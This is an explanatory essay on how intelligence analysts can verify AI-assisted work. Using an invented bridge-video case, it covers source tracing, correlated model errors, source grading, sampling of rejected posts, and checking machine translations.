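# Verifying AI-assisted intelligence analysis: geolocation by people, source labels, and model output as a secondary source

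## How intelligence analysis works and where AI models now take part

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into a judgment that someone else can act on. Government agencies such as the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) do much of it in secret, while journalists, human rights groups and companies do similar work with material that anyone can find. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Decision-makers rely on others to observe and interpret for them because they cannot attend another government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves. As a result, the person who acts on an assessment, meaning a finished analytic judgment, has usually seen none of the evidence for it and trusts that the analyst has.

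AI models are now part of this chain of trust. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, summarise and translate text and write drafts, while other models identify objects in satellite images or match voices. Agencies want these models for their speed, but that speed makes checking harder because an analyst can receive, within seconds, a one-paragraph summary of a thousand documents that nobody has read.

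### From a question to an assessment

In an invented case, a 40-second video appears one morning on a public channel of a messaging app. Its caption is in a language the analyst does not read. The person who posted the video says it shows a railway bridge damaged that morning.

The work starts with a question. Officials who are about to send relief supplies by train want to know whether trains can still cross the river there. They need to know the state of the track more urgently than who caused the damage. During collection, someone saves the video and the post around it, looks for other footage and local news, and perhaps orders a satellite image. This material comes in several formats and languages, and processing makes it usable. A person or a machine translates the caption, transcribes the voices, extracts still frames from the video, and does triage, sorting the material into what the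 analyst will read and what to set aside.

The next step is analysis in the narrow sense. The analyst has to work out whether this is the bridge in question or another with similar piers, whether the damage happened this morning or last year, and whether it would stop a train or only closes the footpath. The analyst weighs the rival explanations, then writes down a judgment and how confident they are in it. The report goes to the officials, who send the train or hold it back. If they then ask about the road bridge downstream, the process starts again, which is why intelligence services call it a cycle.

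An assessment leaves out much of the work behind it. The officials may receive two sentences about the bridge. An essayist in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes the other hypotheses the analyst considered and the source biases the analyst allowed for as a "lost layer of metadata." Readers therefore had difficulty checking an assessment even when people did every step.

### Public information, commercial information and OSINT

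Public information is material that anyone can see or obtain without special access, such as the bridge video on its open channel. Commercial information is material that a company sells, such as a satellite image of the river bought from an imagery firm. A single piece of either, in its original form, is an open-source item. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence made only from such items to answer a defined question. For example, a short assessment of whether trains can cross the bridge, based on the video and the purchased image, would be OSINT. The video alone would not be, because someone must check and interpret it before it can help answer the question.

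Intelligence agencies handle this material in bulk. Starks (2026) confirmed in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing it in November 2026. A security adviser quoted in the article said such systems usually take in news, satellite imagery and paid data feeds, among other inputs. Volz, Pager and Barnes add in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that vendor data can be highly revealing when combined with other data, and that spy agencies use open material alongside their other sources. One sentence about the bridge could therefore rest on a public video, a purchased image and an intercepted phone call, each of which needs its own kind of check.

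### Verification and corroboration

Verification means checking a claim against the evidence it rests on. For the bridge, an analyst would compare the piers, the river bank and the buildings in the video with a map or satellite image, and look for signs of when it was filmed. Corroboration means support from a second source that does not depend on the first. If the railway company cancels its trains because its own engineers inspected the bridge and found damage, that corroborates the claim.

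People easily confuse verification with corroboration. If twenty channels carry the bridge video by noon but all copied it from the first post, the analyst still has one source. A video can also pass every check on place and time and still be the only evidence that the track is unusable, in which case the video is verified but the claim is uncorroborated. Or two residents may independently report damage to the bridge while the video turns out to show another bridge in another year. The analyst then has to remove the video from the report but can keep the claim, based on the residents' accounts.

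### What models do at each stage

The case for using machines is clearest in processing, the stage that handles the most material. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, runs a Human Language Technology program that automates translation and speaker identification across more than 90 languages, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Speaker identification compares a recorded voice with stored samples and estimates whose it is. Analysts use the output to narrow millions of intercepts to the fraction that looks relevant. An intercept that the software mistranslates or assigns to the wrong speaker may never reach a person.

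The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has the same problem with imagery. It produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is drawn from imagery and other location data. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the amount of such data could triple over five to ten years as new satellites come into service. The agency handles this volume mainly with object detection, in which a model learns from a large set of images whose objects people have labeled, then marks likely matches in new images and video. NGA does this through its share of Maven, a Pentagon program that also supports military targeting. A second program, ASPEN, which began in May 2023, is meant to automate more of the monitoring of known sites and the search for activity at unknown ones. NGA also plans to use AI in collection, through a service that would continuously offer options to the people who direct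 its satellites.

NGA credits Maven with advancing several objectives, including model accuracy that can "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. It gives no error rates with that claim, and a single rate would be of limited use because performance depends on the object. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum, in *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs*, explain that such models do well with a well-defined object that has plenty of varied training images, such as a cat, and badly with a novel weapon that few images show. A half-collapsed span of an unusual bridge would probably also be difficult, because few training images would show anything like it.

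The best-known system for reading and summarising text is OSIRIS, which the CIA built for the whole US intelligence community. Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* reported in 2023 that the planned chatbot would summarise open-source material with citations and answer an analyst's further questions. The CIA's technology chief told Fortune (2024) that summarising was the agency's main use of language models, because no open-source analyst could digest everything that comes in each day. The official said that analysts then examine the details and must still be able to explain the data they cite and how they reached their conclusions.

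The same official told Fortune that the CIA runs other algorithms over huge amounts of foreign-language content, including video. The two answers suggest that a summary can rest on a machine translation of a machine transcript. An error in the transcript then passes into the translation and the summary, and the text reads more smoothly at each step. The citations help only if the analyst follows them past the translated text to the recording.

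AI models have also begun to be used in the last stage, when reports are sent out. In *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions*, Edwards (2026) quotes Eric Miller, an open-source adviser at the Defense Intelligence Agency, on using AI to sift tens of millions of pieces of data. Miller reasoned that more products would then have to go out faster, which would also require automation. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it does not identify those products.

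### The CIA's AI "co-workers"

CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis spoke about the agency's plans for AI on 9 April 2026 at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. He expects the agency to build AI "coworkers" into its analytics platforms in the coming years, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They would help with triage, flag trends, and "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards" (tradecraft is the profession's word for its working methods). Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He also expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

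Drafting is hard to separate from thinking at the point Ellis mentioned. A key judgment is the conclusion at the top of a report, and some readers get no further. To draft the key judgment about the bridge, a model has to choose between "damaged" and "impassable", and that choice is most of the analysis. An analyst can overrule it, but only after looking at what it is based on.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people contributed to it. Semafor's headline was *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* calls the report "fully autonomous", but it cites Politico and so isn't independent support for Politico's version. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary, calls it "AI-assisted".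 The difference matters for verification because an AI-assisted report presumably has an analyst who knows which sources support which claim, while a fully autonomous one may not, unless someone went through it afterwards. None of these outlets reported what the document was about, what material the model worked from or whether anyone reviewed the text before release.

The agency's leaders know that the methods are unsettled. By Ellis's account, analysts have begun to try out ways of evaluating and validating what AI contributes, and of citing it in their work, a remark that The Cipher Brief gives in paraphrase. The same piece credits Ellis with four open questions:

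- how analysts should source and validate AI-assisted analysis
- how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves
- how to tell machine synthesis from human judgment
- what standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence

The CIA has begun adopting AI before these questions have been answered. In the prepared text of a June speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA Director John Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", but said that good intelligence will always need human judgment. MeriTalk reported that Ellis told a cybersecurity conference in September that the CIA was already giving its officers advanced models.

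### How a report can lose its evidence

Fluent model output can enter a report without anyone having seen the evidence behind it. Suppose a translation model translates the caption of the bridge video as "bridge destroyed this morning". A second model receives that line together with nineteen reposts of the video and writes the summary "multiple local sources report the destruction of the bridge". A drafting tool turns the summary into a key judgment that trains cannot cross. The analyst, who has forty other items to finish before a deadline, finds the paragraph clear and plausible and approves it. Nobody has watched the 40-second video, which might show a train crossing the bridge.

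Analysts relied on other people's summaries long before language models existed, and people also misread captions. But an analyst can ask a colleague what she read and why she believed it. A generative model may give a different answer when asked again, and Torres Sepulveda and Yolum consider this disqualifying for now. They contrast generative models with older machine learning, such as the model that BuzzFeed News journalists tried to train to find unidentified prisons in satellite images of China. Most of these older tools return the same output for the same input, so a second person can reproduce the result. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum think investigators are perhaps safer using generative AI only for experiments or to help build the older kind of tool.

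Agencies that already depend on machine summaries are unlikely to take that advice, and the objection may be stronger than it needs to be. A checker can test a summary without regenerating it, by comparing a saved copy with the items it came from. The Cipher Brief essay even predicts that well-designed AI tools will improve matters by recording each step of an analyst's work in a log that others can search and audit. That depends on someone deciding to keep such a log, and on what the rules require.

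No single official standard covers the whole path from first post to finished assessment, but three kinds of rules each cover part of it. Government directives, chiefly those of the US Director of National Intelligence, tell agency analysts how to describe their sources and express uncertainty. Investigators' methods, developed in practice and published by journalists and research groups such as Bellingcat, show how to establish where and when an image was made. Legal evidence protocols, the best known being the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, set out how to collect and preserve online material so that a court can rely on it. Only the directives bind a US government analyst who handles the bridge video, but the analyst also needs the investigators' methods to locate the bridge and the legal protocols' preservation practices to show a year later that the file is unchanged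 since it appeared on the channel that morning.

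## Treating model output as a secondary source

Preserving the bridge video doesn't help if the assessment relies on a model's description of it. Historians call a source secondary when it reports or interprets other material. A textbook account of a treaty is secondary, so a careful historian reads the treaty itself before quoting its terms. A model's summary, translation or answer is also a secondary source. An analyst can use it to decide where to look, but the support for a claim is the underlying open-source item, which the assessment should cite.

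Journalists and investigators already follow versions of this rule. In 2023 the news agency AP told its staff to treat anything from a generative tool as "unvetted source material". MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that AP's revised guidelines allow AI for early research, translation and document summaries but still leave source verification to journalists. The OSINTion's *AI Tools in OSINT*, a guide for investigators, asks them to check any model output about a specific person, organisation, place, date or event against a primary source.

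The rule would apply even if models never misread anything. An accurate summary of a false post repeats the false claim, and someone has to open the post to find out who wrote it and whether they were near the bridge.

### From the claim back to the item

To check the bridge summary's claim that "multiple local sources report the destruction of the bridge", the analyst first has to find the evidence behind it. This may take more than one click, because a citation can lead to a news article that only repeats the post. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers left 77 comments on web sources they had flagged, and several asked for the primary source. The bridge claim traces back to the video and its caption.

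The analyst then watches all 40 seconds and reads the caption in its original language. An analyst who does not know the language needs someone who does, at least for the words the claim depends on. The OSINTion regards a machine translation as a working draft, since models still make mistakes with slang, sarcasm and coded language. The verb translated as "destroyed" in the caption might mean "hit".

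The analyst next decides how far to believe the post. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* argues that reliability varies with the subject and over time. A channel that has posted accurate train times for years may be unreliable on structural damage. The analyst should ask whether the person who posted the video had direct access, how accurate their past claims of this type were, who gains from this version of events, and whether the account has changed hands.

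The analyst can decide what to do with the claim only after that, and can often keep part of it. If the video shows a hole in the footpath and a clear track, the analyst keeps "damage to the bridge", removes "destruction", and changes "multiple local sources" to "one channel". A long draft contains many such claims, and the analyst has to trace each one separately.

Some sentences have no supporting item because they are judgments, such as a forecast that railway repairs will take a week. In *What AI Can't Be Trained On*, Jacob H distinguishes reproducible reasoning from verifiable answers. A colleague can follow every step towards such a forecast and still be unable to confirm it that day. The analyst can trace the premises, such as the extent of the damage and the railway's record on earlier repairs, but has to take responsibility for inferring "a week" from them.

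Nobody has settled how to check this kind of tracing across many machine-written summaries. The intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing poses this as a research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

### When no item turns up

Sometimes an analyst cannot trace a claim to any source other than the model, because the link is dead, the cited page does not contain the claim, or the model gave no citation. The analyst should then remove the claim from the assessment rather than keep it with "reportedly" or "low confidence" in front of it, because those phrases describe weak evidence and here the analyst has none.

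The claim may still be true, so the analyst lists it as a lead and notes where they searched. It can also guide further collection, such as a call to the railway company or an order for a satellite image. The officials waiting to send the train need to hear that the state of the track is unknown, because they would mistake a guess for a finding.

A deleted post is harder to verify. If a system summarised the post without keeping a copy, an analyst can check the summary against the original only if a repost or web archive has preserved it. Otherwise, the analyst can mention the summary as the only surviving trace of the post, but it is far too weak a basis for a decision such as sending a train across a bridge.

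The one exception is when officials want to know how a foreign government's chatbot answers questions about the bridge. The chatbot's answer is then a primary source, and the analyst saves and cites it as one.

### Two summaries of one post

The reposts of the bridge video are an example of circular reporting, in which one claim reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like agreement between sources. The OSINTion calls this the "laundry cycle". *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on testimony in intelligence work, uses the reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a cautionary example. It argues that if agencies had traced those reports back, they would probably have found that the reports converged on political organisations in the West and not on events in Iraq.

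A small calculation shows how much this matters. Before seeing any report, the analyst puts the chance of serious damage at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report of damage is four times as likely to appear if the bridge is damaged as if it is intact. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4:

- One report gives 1/4 × 4 = 1, which is even odds, or 50 per cent.
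- Two independent reports give 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

Two model summaries of the same post leave the analyst's confidence in its claim at 50 per cent, because only one person has reported anything. Counting the summaries as two reports would wrongly raise that confidence to 80 per cent, and counting a third would raise it to 94 per cent.

Even 50 per cent assumes that the summaries are faithful. Suppose such a post appears in 80 per cent of cases with damage and 20 per cent without, and the model gets the post wrong one time in ten, either omitting the damage or inventing it. One summary then multiplies the odds by about 2.8, which raises the analyst's estimate to only 42 per cent. A second model with independent errors raises it to 49. Opening the post gets the analyst to 50 immediately, and adding more models can't exceed that because they provide evidence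 only of what the post says.

Reliability also falls as information passes along a chain of sources. *From Unreliable Sources* multiplies the reliability of each link, so if information with a reliability of 0.5 is passed on by a source with a reliability of 0.9, the result has a reliability of 0.45. By the same calculation, if a recording is transcribed by machine, translated and then summarised, and each step preserves 90 per cent of the content, about 73 per cent remains.

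Matching details can mislead an analyst further. According to the essay, two strangers would give the same seven-digit number by coincidence only one time in ten million, so a match must have a common origin. But that origin could be a real event or one person's invention. When two summaries of the post both put the damage on the third span from the east bank, they both got that detail from the post, so their agreement is not additional evidence about the bridge.

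### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also answer from memory or run separate searches, so no single post obviously connects their answers. Their agreement is still weak corroboration if they learned from the same data or retrieved the same pages. Researchers have begun to measure how weak it is.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard (33 per cent expected by chance) and 42 per cent on the other (13 per cent by chance). Shared errors were more common between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even from different developers. Using a more accurate second model as a check may therefore make the problem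 worse. When the researchers used some models to mark others' answers, the markers overrated models weaker than themselves because both made the same mistakes.

The effect is stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

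In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions that had already resolved. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the dependence between models. Spiro calculates errors by subtracting the same yes-or-no outcome from every model's forecast, so even independent guesses would produce correlated errors. If forecasters picked numbers at random between 30 and 70 per cent, and half the outcomes were yes, their errors would correlate at about 0.95. The models are also from the GPT-4o generation. The counts of identical wrong answers are better evidence of dependence.

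Those counts leave out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this, the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both are wrong in the same way. In an invented example, two models answer 100 questions. Both are right on 80, both give the same wrong answer on 8, and only one is right on the other 12, six times for each model. Each model alone is right 86 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are right in 80 cases out of 88, or 91 per cent. An analyst who assumed that their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options would expect 99 per cent.

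Exam questions differ from bridge videos, and 15 people might choose the same wrong option as 15 models. But shared error weakens corroboration whatever its cause. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) used two separate model-assisted readings of the same 24 abstracts and did not treat their agreement as equivalent to agreement between human coders. A second model is more useful when its output disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong and the analyst knows which item to check first.

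### Where the rule is hard to apply

A chatbot may answer from its training and name no source. The answer draws on thousands of pages, and nobody can recover which ones mattered, so it is only a lead, however confident it sounds. It may be out of date, and the wording of the question can change it. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* describes how staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS gave Google's Gemini a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv. Asked neutrally, the model named Kyiv. When the question mentioned the Los Angeles fires, it placed the photo in Los Angeles and added invented context. Asking the chatbot for its source afterwards is risky, because models can fabricate citations. It is better to look for a document that would settle the point, such as a railway's own network map.

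An object detector that marks damaged bridges in satellite images is different because it works directly on the images, and people can measure how often it errs. If the analyst has time to look at the image, the ordinary rule of checking the source is enough. With 50,000 images that is impossible, so the detector's count has to serve as evidence. It can do so if someone has measured the detector's error rate on similar images. Nicholas Clark, a statistician and former special operations intelligence officer, describes in CTC Sentinel (2025) a model for finding buildings and road junctions that did very badly in North Africa when it relied on European data. Even an accurate error rate from Europe could have been of no use in North Africa.

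The analyst also needs to know how common the object is. If a detector flags 90 per cent of damaged bridges and wrongly flags 5 per cent of intact ones, a flag multiplies the odds of damage by 18. If one bridge in a hundred is damaged, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15 per cent, so roughly five flagged bridges in six are intact. Running the same detector again on the same image adds no evidence. A person should look at each flagged image before anyone reports that bridge as damaged.

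Patterns that no single item shows remain difficult to verify. A model might sort 8,000 posts and find that complaints about train delays doubled in a week. Citing one complaint would not show that complaints had doubled. But discarding such results would be a mistake, since the essay in The Cipher Brief argues that a large structured record lets machines trace consequences that people follow poorly. The evidence is the whole collection together with the method of counting, as in a survey.

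The OSINTion treats these patterns as hypotheses. Before using one as evidence, analysts can remove the reposts, write down what counts as a complaint, and have people label a random sample from both weeks without seeing the model's labels. If they disagree with 10 of the model's 200 labels, the estimated error rate is about 5 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 9 per cent. Errors at that rate would not explain a doubling in complaints unless they were concentrated in one week, but they might explain a 4 per cent rise.

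Results from other projects cannot replace this sample. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), 32 of 46 models reached the researchers' threshold for reliable agreement with human experts, a score of 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The worst model scored 0.169. For a 2025 thesis summarised by Air University, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek categorise the aims of historical wars. ChatGPT matched a human team in 60 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 per cent.

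### Tool, instrument or source

Not everyone would call model output a secondary source. MeriTalk quotes Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, as saying of generative AI, "It's an analytic tool. It's not a substitute for an analyst." This view fits a model that only finds or sorts items, much like a search engine, which analysts don't cite and whose results they are responsible for using. It fits less well when the model writes sentences, because those sentences contain claims the analyst did not make and may not notice, such as a description of one channel as "multiple local sources".

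The instrument view suits detectors and, with sampling, patterns, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot's prose. Clark objects that language models do not quantify the uncertainty in their output. Analysts can measure a model's errors by testing it themselves, but the results apply only to the kind of task they tested.

In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, former intelligence officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears argue for treating a model as a source in its own right and handling it like a human informant. They would choose it for its record on the particular task, save every question and answer, note which answers other evidence supports, and drop it when it keeps failing on questions that matter. The US citation standard covers AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network, which gives this view some support.

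This is good advice on handling, but informants are valuable because they have direct access to events, which a language model lacks. A model that summarises the bridge post did not see the damage, so its summary is not a second eyewitness account. Analysts can apply the informant-handling methods to model output while still counting the post as the only source for the damage.

### Why a model has no fixed grade

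An informant would also get a grade. NATO forces and others use the Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. Dragos reproduces the definitions from a NATO agreement of January 2003:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
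|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Evaluators set the letter and the number separately, so a report from a usually reliable source can be rated B6. An F means that nobody has used the source before, not that the source is unreliable. A 1 requires certainty that the information comes from a different source than the existing reports, so two summaries of one post cannot qualify. A 2 is looser, because the quantity and quality of previous reports may be enough when nobody can guarantee independence. A hurried evaluator could therefore count nineteen reposts as quantity and raise the bridge claim to a 2 with no new witness.

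In the bridge case, the analyst grades the channel and its post. If the channel is new and the analyst has nothing to compare the claim with, the report is an F6, no matter how good the model summarising it is.

Giving the model its own letter has a different problem, because a letter sums up a track record and a model's record does not carry over from one use to the next. The same model might deserve an A for transcribing English news broadcasts and a D for captions in a regional dialect. O'Neil and colleagues advise treating an updated model as a new source and testing it again. In the study of humanitarian transcripts, the same underlying model could be reliable with its reasoning mode on and fall below the threshold with it off. Changing the prompt can also change the output a lot, as the Kyiv photo shows.

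Human sources vary too, but analysts can ask a model 500 questions with known answers before they rely on it. Instead of a letter grade, they can then record the number of errors and items tested, along with the version, settings, task, language, prompt and date. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an adversary can build a source's reputation with many true but trivial reports before passing on one harmful lie. A test made up of easy captions can give a model an equally undeserved reputation even without an adversary, so the test should include captions as difficult as the one on the bridge video.

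## Checking what a model collected, translated and set aside

Tracing a claim back to its post only works for posts that reached the analyst. When a model does the triage, some posts about the bridge never do, and no sentence in the draft leads back to them. A reader checking the draft can therefore catch mistakes in what it says, but not posts that were wrongly left out.

Setting aside a relevant post during triage can also do more harm than letting an irrelevant one through. An irrelevant post takes a minute of the analyst's time. A relevant post that the model sets aside is missing from every later stage, and if it had the only photo of a cracked pier, the officials may send the train without knowing about the damage.

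### Precision and recall

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 posts from the area and passes 500 to the analyst, who reads them all and finds 400 relevant to the state of the bridge. Precision is the share of the selected posts that are relevant, here 80 per cent. Recall is the share of all the relevant posts that the model selected. The analyst cannot calculate recall yet without knowing how many relevant posts are among the 9,500 rejects. Recall is 80 per cent if there are 100 and 10 per cent if there are 3,600, but the 500 selected posts are the same in both cases.

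Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking the selected posts, however carefully, cannot show how many relevant posts were rejected. A method that uses only judgments about the 500 selected posts must give the same answer whether none of the rejects is relevant or all of them are, so the only upper limit on misses it can guarantee is all 9,500 rejects. Chatbots that answer from retrieved documents have the same problem, because comparing an answer with the retrieved passages cannot reveal a passage the search missed.

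When most of the documents a search returns are relevant, searchers can wrongly believe they have found most of the relevant documents. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones. On average they had found only 20 per cent, though 79 per cent of what they retrieved was relevant. The searchers used keywords, and Grossman and Cormack have an interest in the comparison because they own the trademark on a machine-learning alternative. But mistaking precise results for complete ones is a human error that a better search tool does not correct.

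### Sampling the rejected pile

The remedy is to read some of the documents the model rejected. Lawyers who use software to review documents for court cases call this an elusion test. Elusion is the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

Before starting, the analyst fixes the model, the prompt and the cut-off, and writes down what counts as relevant. They then draw a random sample of 300 from the 9,500 posts the model rejected, and someone reads all 300. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing the rejected posts with ones the model selected and hiding which is which, because knowing how the model classified a post influences the reader.

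If the reader finds nothing relevant in the 300, the pile may still contain relevant posts. If a fraction p of the rejects is relevant, the chance that 300 random draws all miss them is about (1 − p)^300. For p = 1 per cent, that is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and the chance is lower for any larger p. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the model missed at most about 95 posts (1 per cent of 9,500), and its recall is at least 400 / (400 + 95), or about 81 per cent.

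One or two finds change this a lot. The exact formula that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for a pile of known size is slightly tighter than the rough calculation, and produces these figures for the example:

| Relevant posts among the 300 | Best estimate of posts missed | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92 | 81% |
| 1 | 32 | 147 | 73% |
| 2 | 63 | 195 | 67% |

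If the analyst finds two missed posts, the best estimate of recall is still a respectable 86 per cent, but the analyst can no longer rule out that a third of the relevant posts are missing.

Elusion, the share of rejected posts that are relevant, is easy to misreport because a low figure doesn't show that the model found most of the relevant posts. If 1 per cent of the whole collection is relevant, a model that rejects everything has an elusion of 1 per cent. The analyst should report how many relevant posts may have been missed next to the 400 found. If the sample turns up misses and the analyst rewrites the prompt to catch them, the next test needs a fresh sample, because the new prompt was written to fix the errors in the old sample.

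By the standard of human reviewers, 81 per cent is probably good enough. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) call 65 per cent recall with 65 per cent precision a good result. That is roughly what one expert achieves when a second expert marks the work, because experts disagree about what is relevant. They also warn that samples of a few hundred or even a few thousand documents can expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

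They also warn, more importantly for intelligence work, that recall multiplies across successive filters, as reliability does along a chain of sources. A keyword search with 70 per cent recall, a model with 80 and a human reviewer with 75 together find 42 per cent of the relevant material. The elusion test above covers only the model. If the search that gathered the 10,000 posts found 70 per cent of the relevant ones that existed, a model with 81 per cent recall leaves the analyst with about 57 per cent of them.

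### Rare but decisive posts

Each rejected post has about a 3 per cent chance of being in the sample (300 out of 9,500). If the model rejected the photo of the cracked pier, the sample will usually miss it and the test will find nothing wrong. A larger sample helps little, because someone would have to read 9,025 of the 9,500 rejected posts to rule out even one missed post with 95 per cent confidence. Recall also counts every post equally, so a model can find 399 complaints about delays, miss the photo of the pier and still score well.

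To find posts like this, the analyst has to search the rejected posts for local spellings of the bridge's name, for words a railway engineer would use, and for pictures posted without text. The analyst can also sample more heavily where misses are likely, for instance among posts that scored just below the cut-off. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to combine several such samples into one overall bound.

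These checks don't guarantee that the analyst will find the photo. Missing it matters most when an assessment relies on a lack of reports. If an analyst has read 800 of 10,000 posts and writes "There are no reports of structural damage," they should also explain how they searched the rest.

### Checking a translation

An elusion test also assumes that the reader recognises every relevant post in the sample. If the reader spots only 80 per cent of them, the upper bound on missed posts has to be divided by 0.8, which raises it from 95 to about 119. Readers are more likely to miss relevant posts in machine translation, because a caption translated into nonsense looks irrelevant to them as well as to the model. Someone who knows the language should read the sample in the original.

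Nobody can do that for everything a model translates, so the question is which errors would change an assessment.

A model may drop a "not" when it translates, though this is now a smaller worry. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) found that six fairly small open models preserved negation almost perfectly in translations involving English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Most of the test sentences were short, with one explicit negative. A caption like "I wouldn't say the bridge is out of use" is harder, so a person should still check any negative that the claim depends on.

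Errors in names are harder to notice. *Towards English* (2026), a study of legal translation between English and Mizo, a language of north-east India, checked 842 names, dates and case numbers that should have come through unchanged. The model reproduced 96.7 per cent of them exactly, dropped 13 and altered 15. In one case it changed "District Councils" to "District Council", which may refer to a different body. At that rate, a report with 30 names would contain about one error, and a reader would have no reason to suspect it. But checking is easy, and even someone who doesn't know the language can often compare names and figures with the original character by character, at least where the script is familiar.

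Translated numbers are worth rechecking when the two languages count differently. Chinese, for example, groups large numbers in ten-thousands, so a translation error can change a figure tenfold. Units are worth rechecking too, because a weight limit in tonnes differs from a limit of the same number of short tons.

A translation can also misstate who did what, because Chinese and Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence and the English version has to supply one. "Hit the bridge last night" can become "they hit the bridge" or "we hit the bridge", and the second version makes the post a confession. Only the surrounding conversation can show which is right, and a system that translates one post at a time does not have that context.

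Slang and dialect remain the hardest to translate. *LQM* (2026), a study of translation errors in Arabic dialects, records Google's Gemini translating an Egyptian invitation to share a meal as "so there's bread and salt between us". The words are right, but an English reader would not know that they refer to the bond between people who have eaten together. In *Alexandria* (2026), a larger test of Arabic dialects, models translated better into English, the direction an English-speaking analyst usually needs, than out of it. The dialects of north-west Africa were the hardest for every model.

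A second model can flag suspicious translations, but it is less reliable when the errors are subtle. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked models to spot serious errors in English-to-German translations and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a set that relied on artificially created errors, but 0.33 on an older set with subtler shifts of meaning. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51 on the subtler set after fine-tuning on about 170,000 labelled examples. Newer models may well do better, but the gap between the two sets is still a reason to distrust any checker whose makers tested it on errors they created themselves.

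A person who reads the language must check the words a claim depends on, anything the report quotes, and any post in dialect or slang that supports a claim. Ideally, this person translates the text before looking at the machine translation, since people tend to accept a fluent answer already in front of them. Machine translation is usually enough for background reading.

All of this requires keeping the original. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a collection of policy documents, does this well by storing each machine translation as a separate document with a reference to its source, so anyone can compare the two.

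### Images and video made to deceive

A perfect translation of the caption doesn't help if the bridge video is fake or shows a flood from three years ago. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the visual investigations team at The New York Times, told the Reuters Institute that the first question about any event is whether it happened. Whether a particular video is genuine is a separate question.

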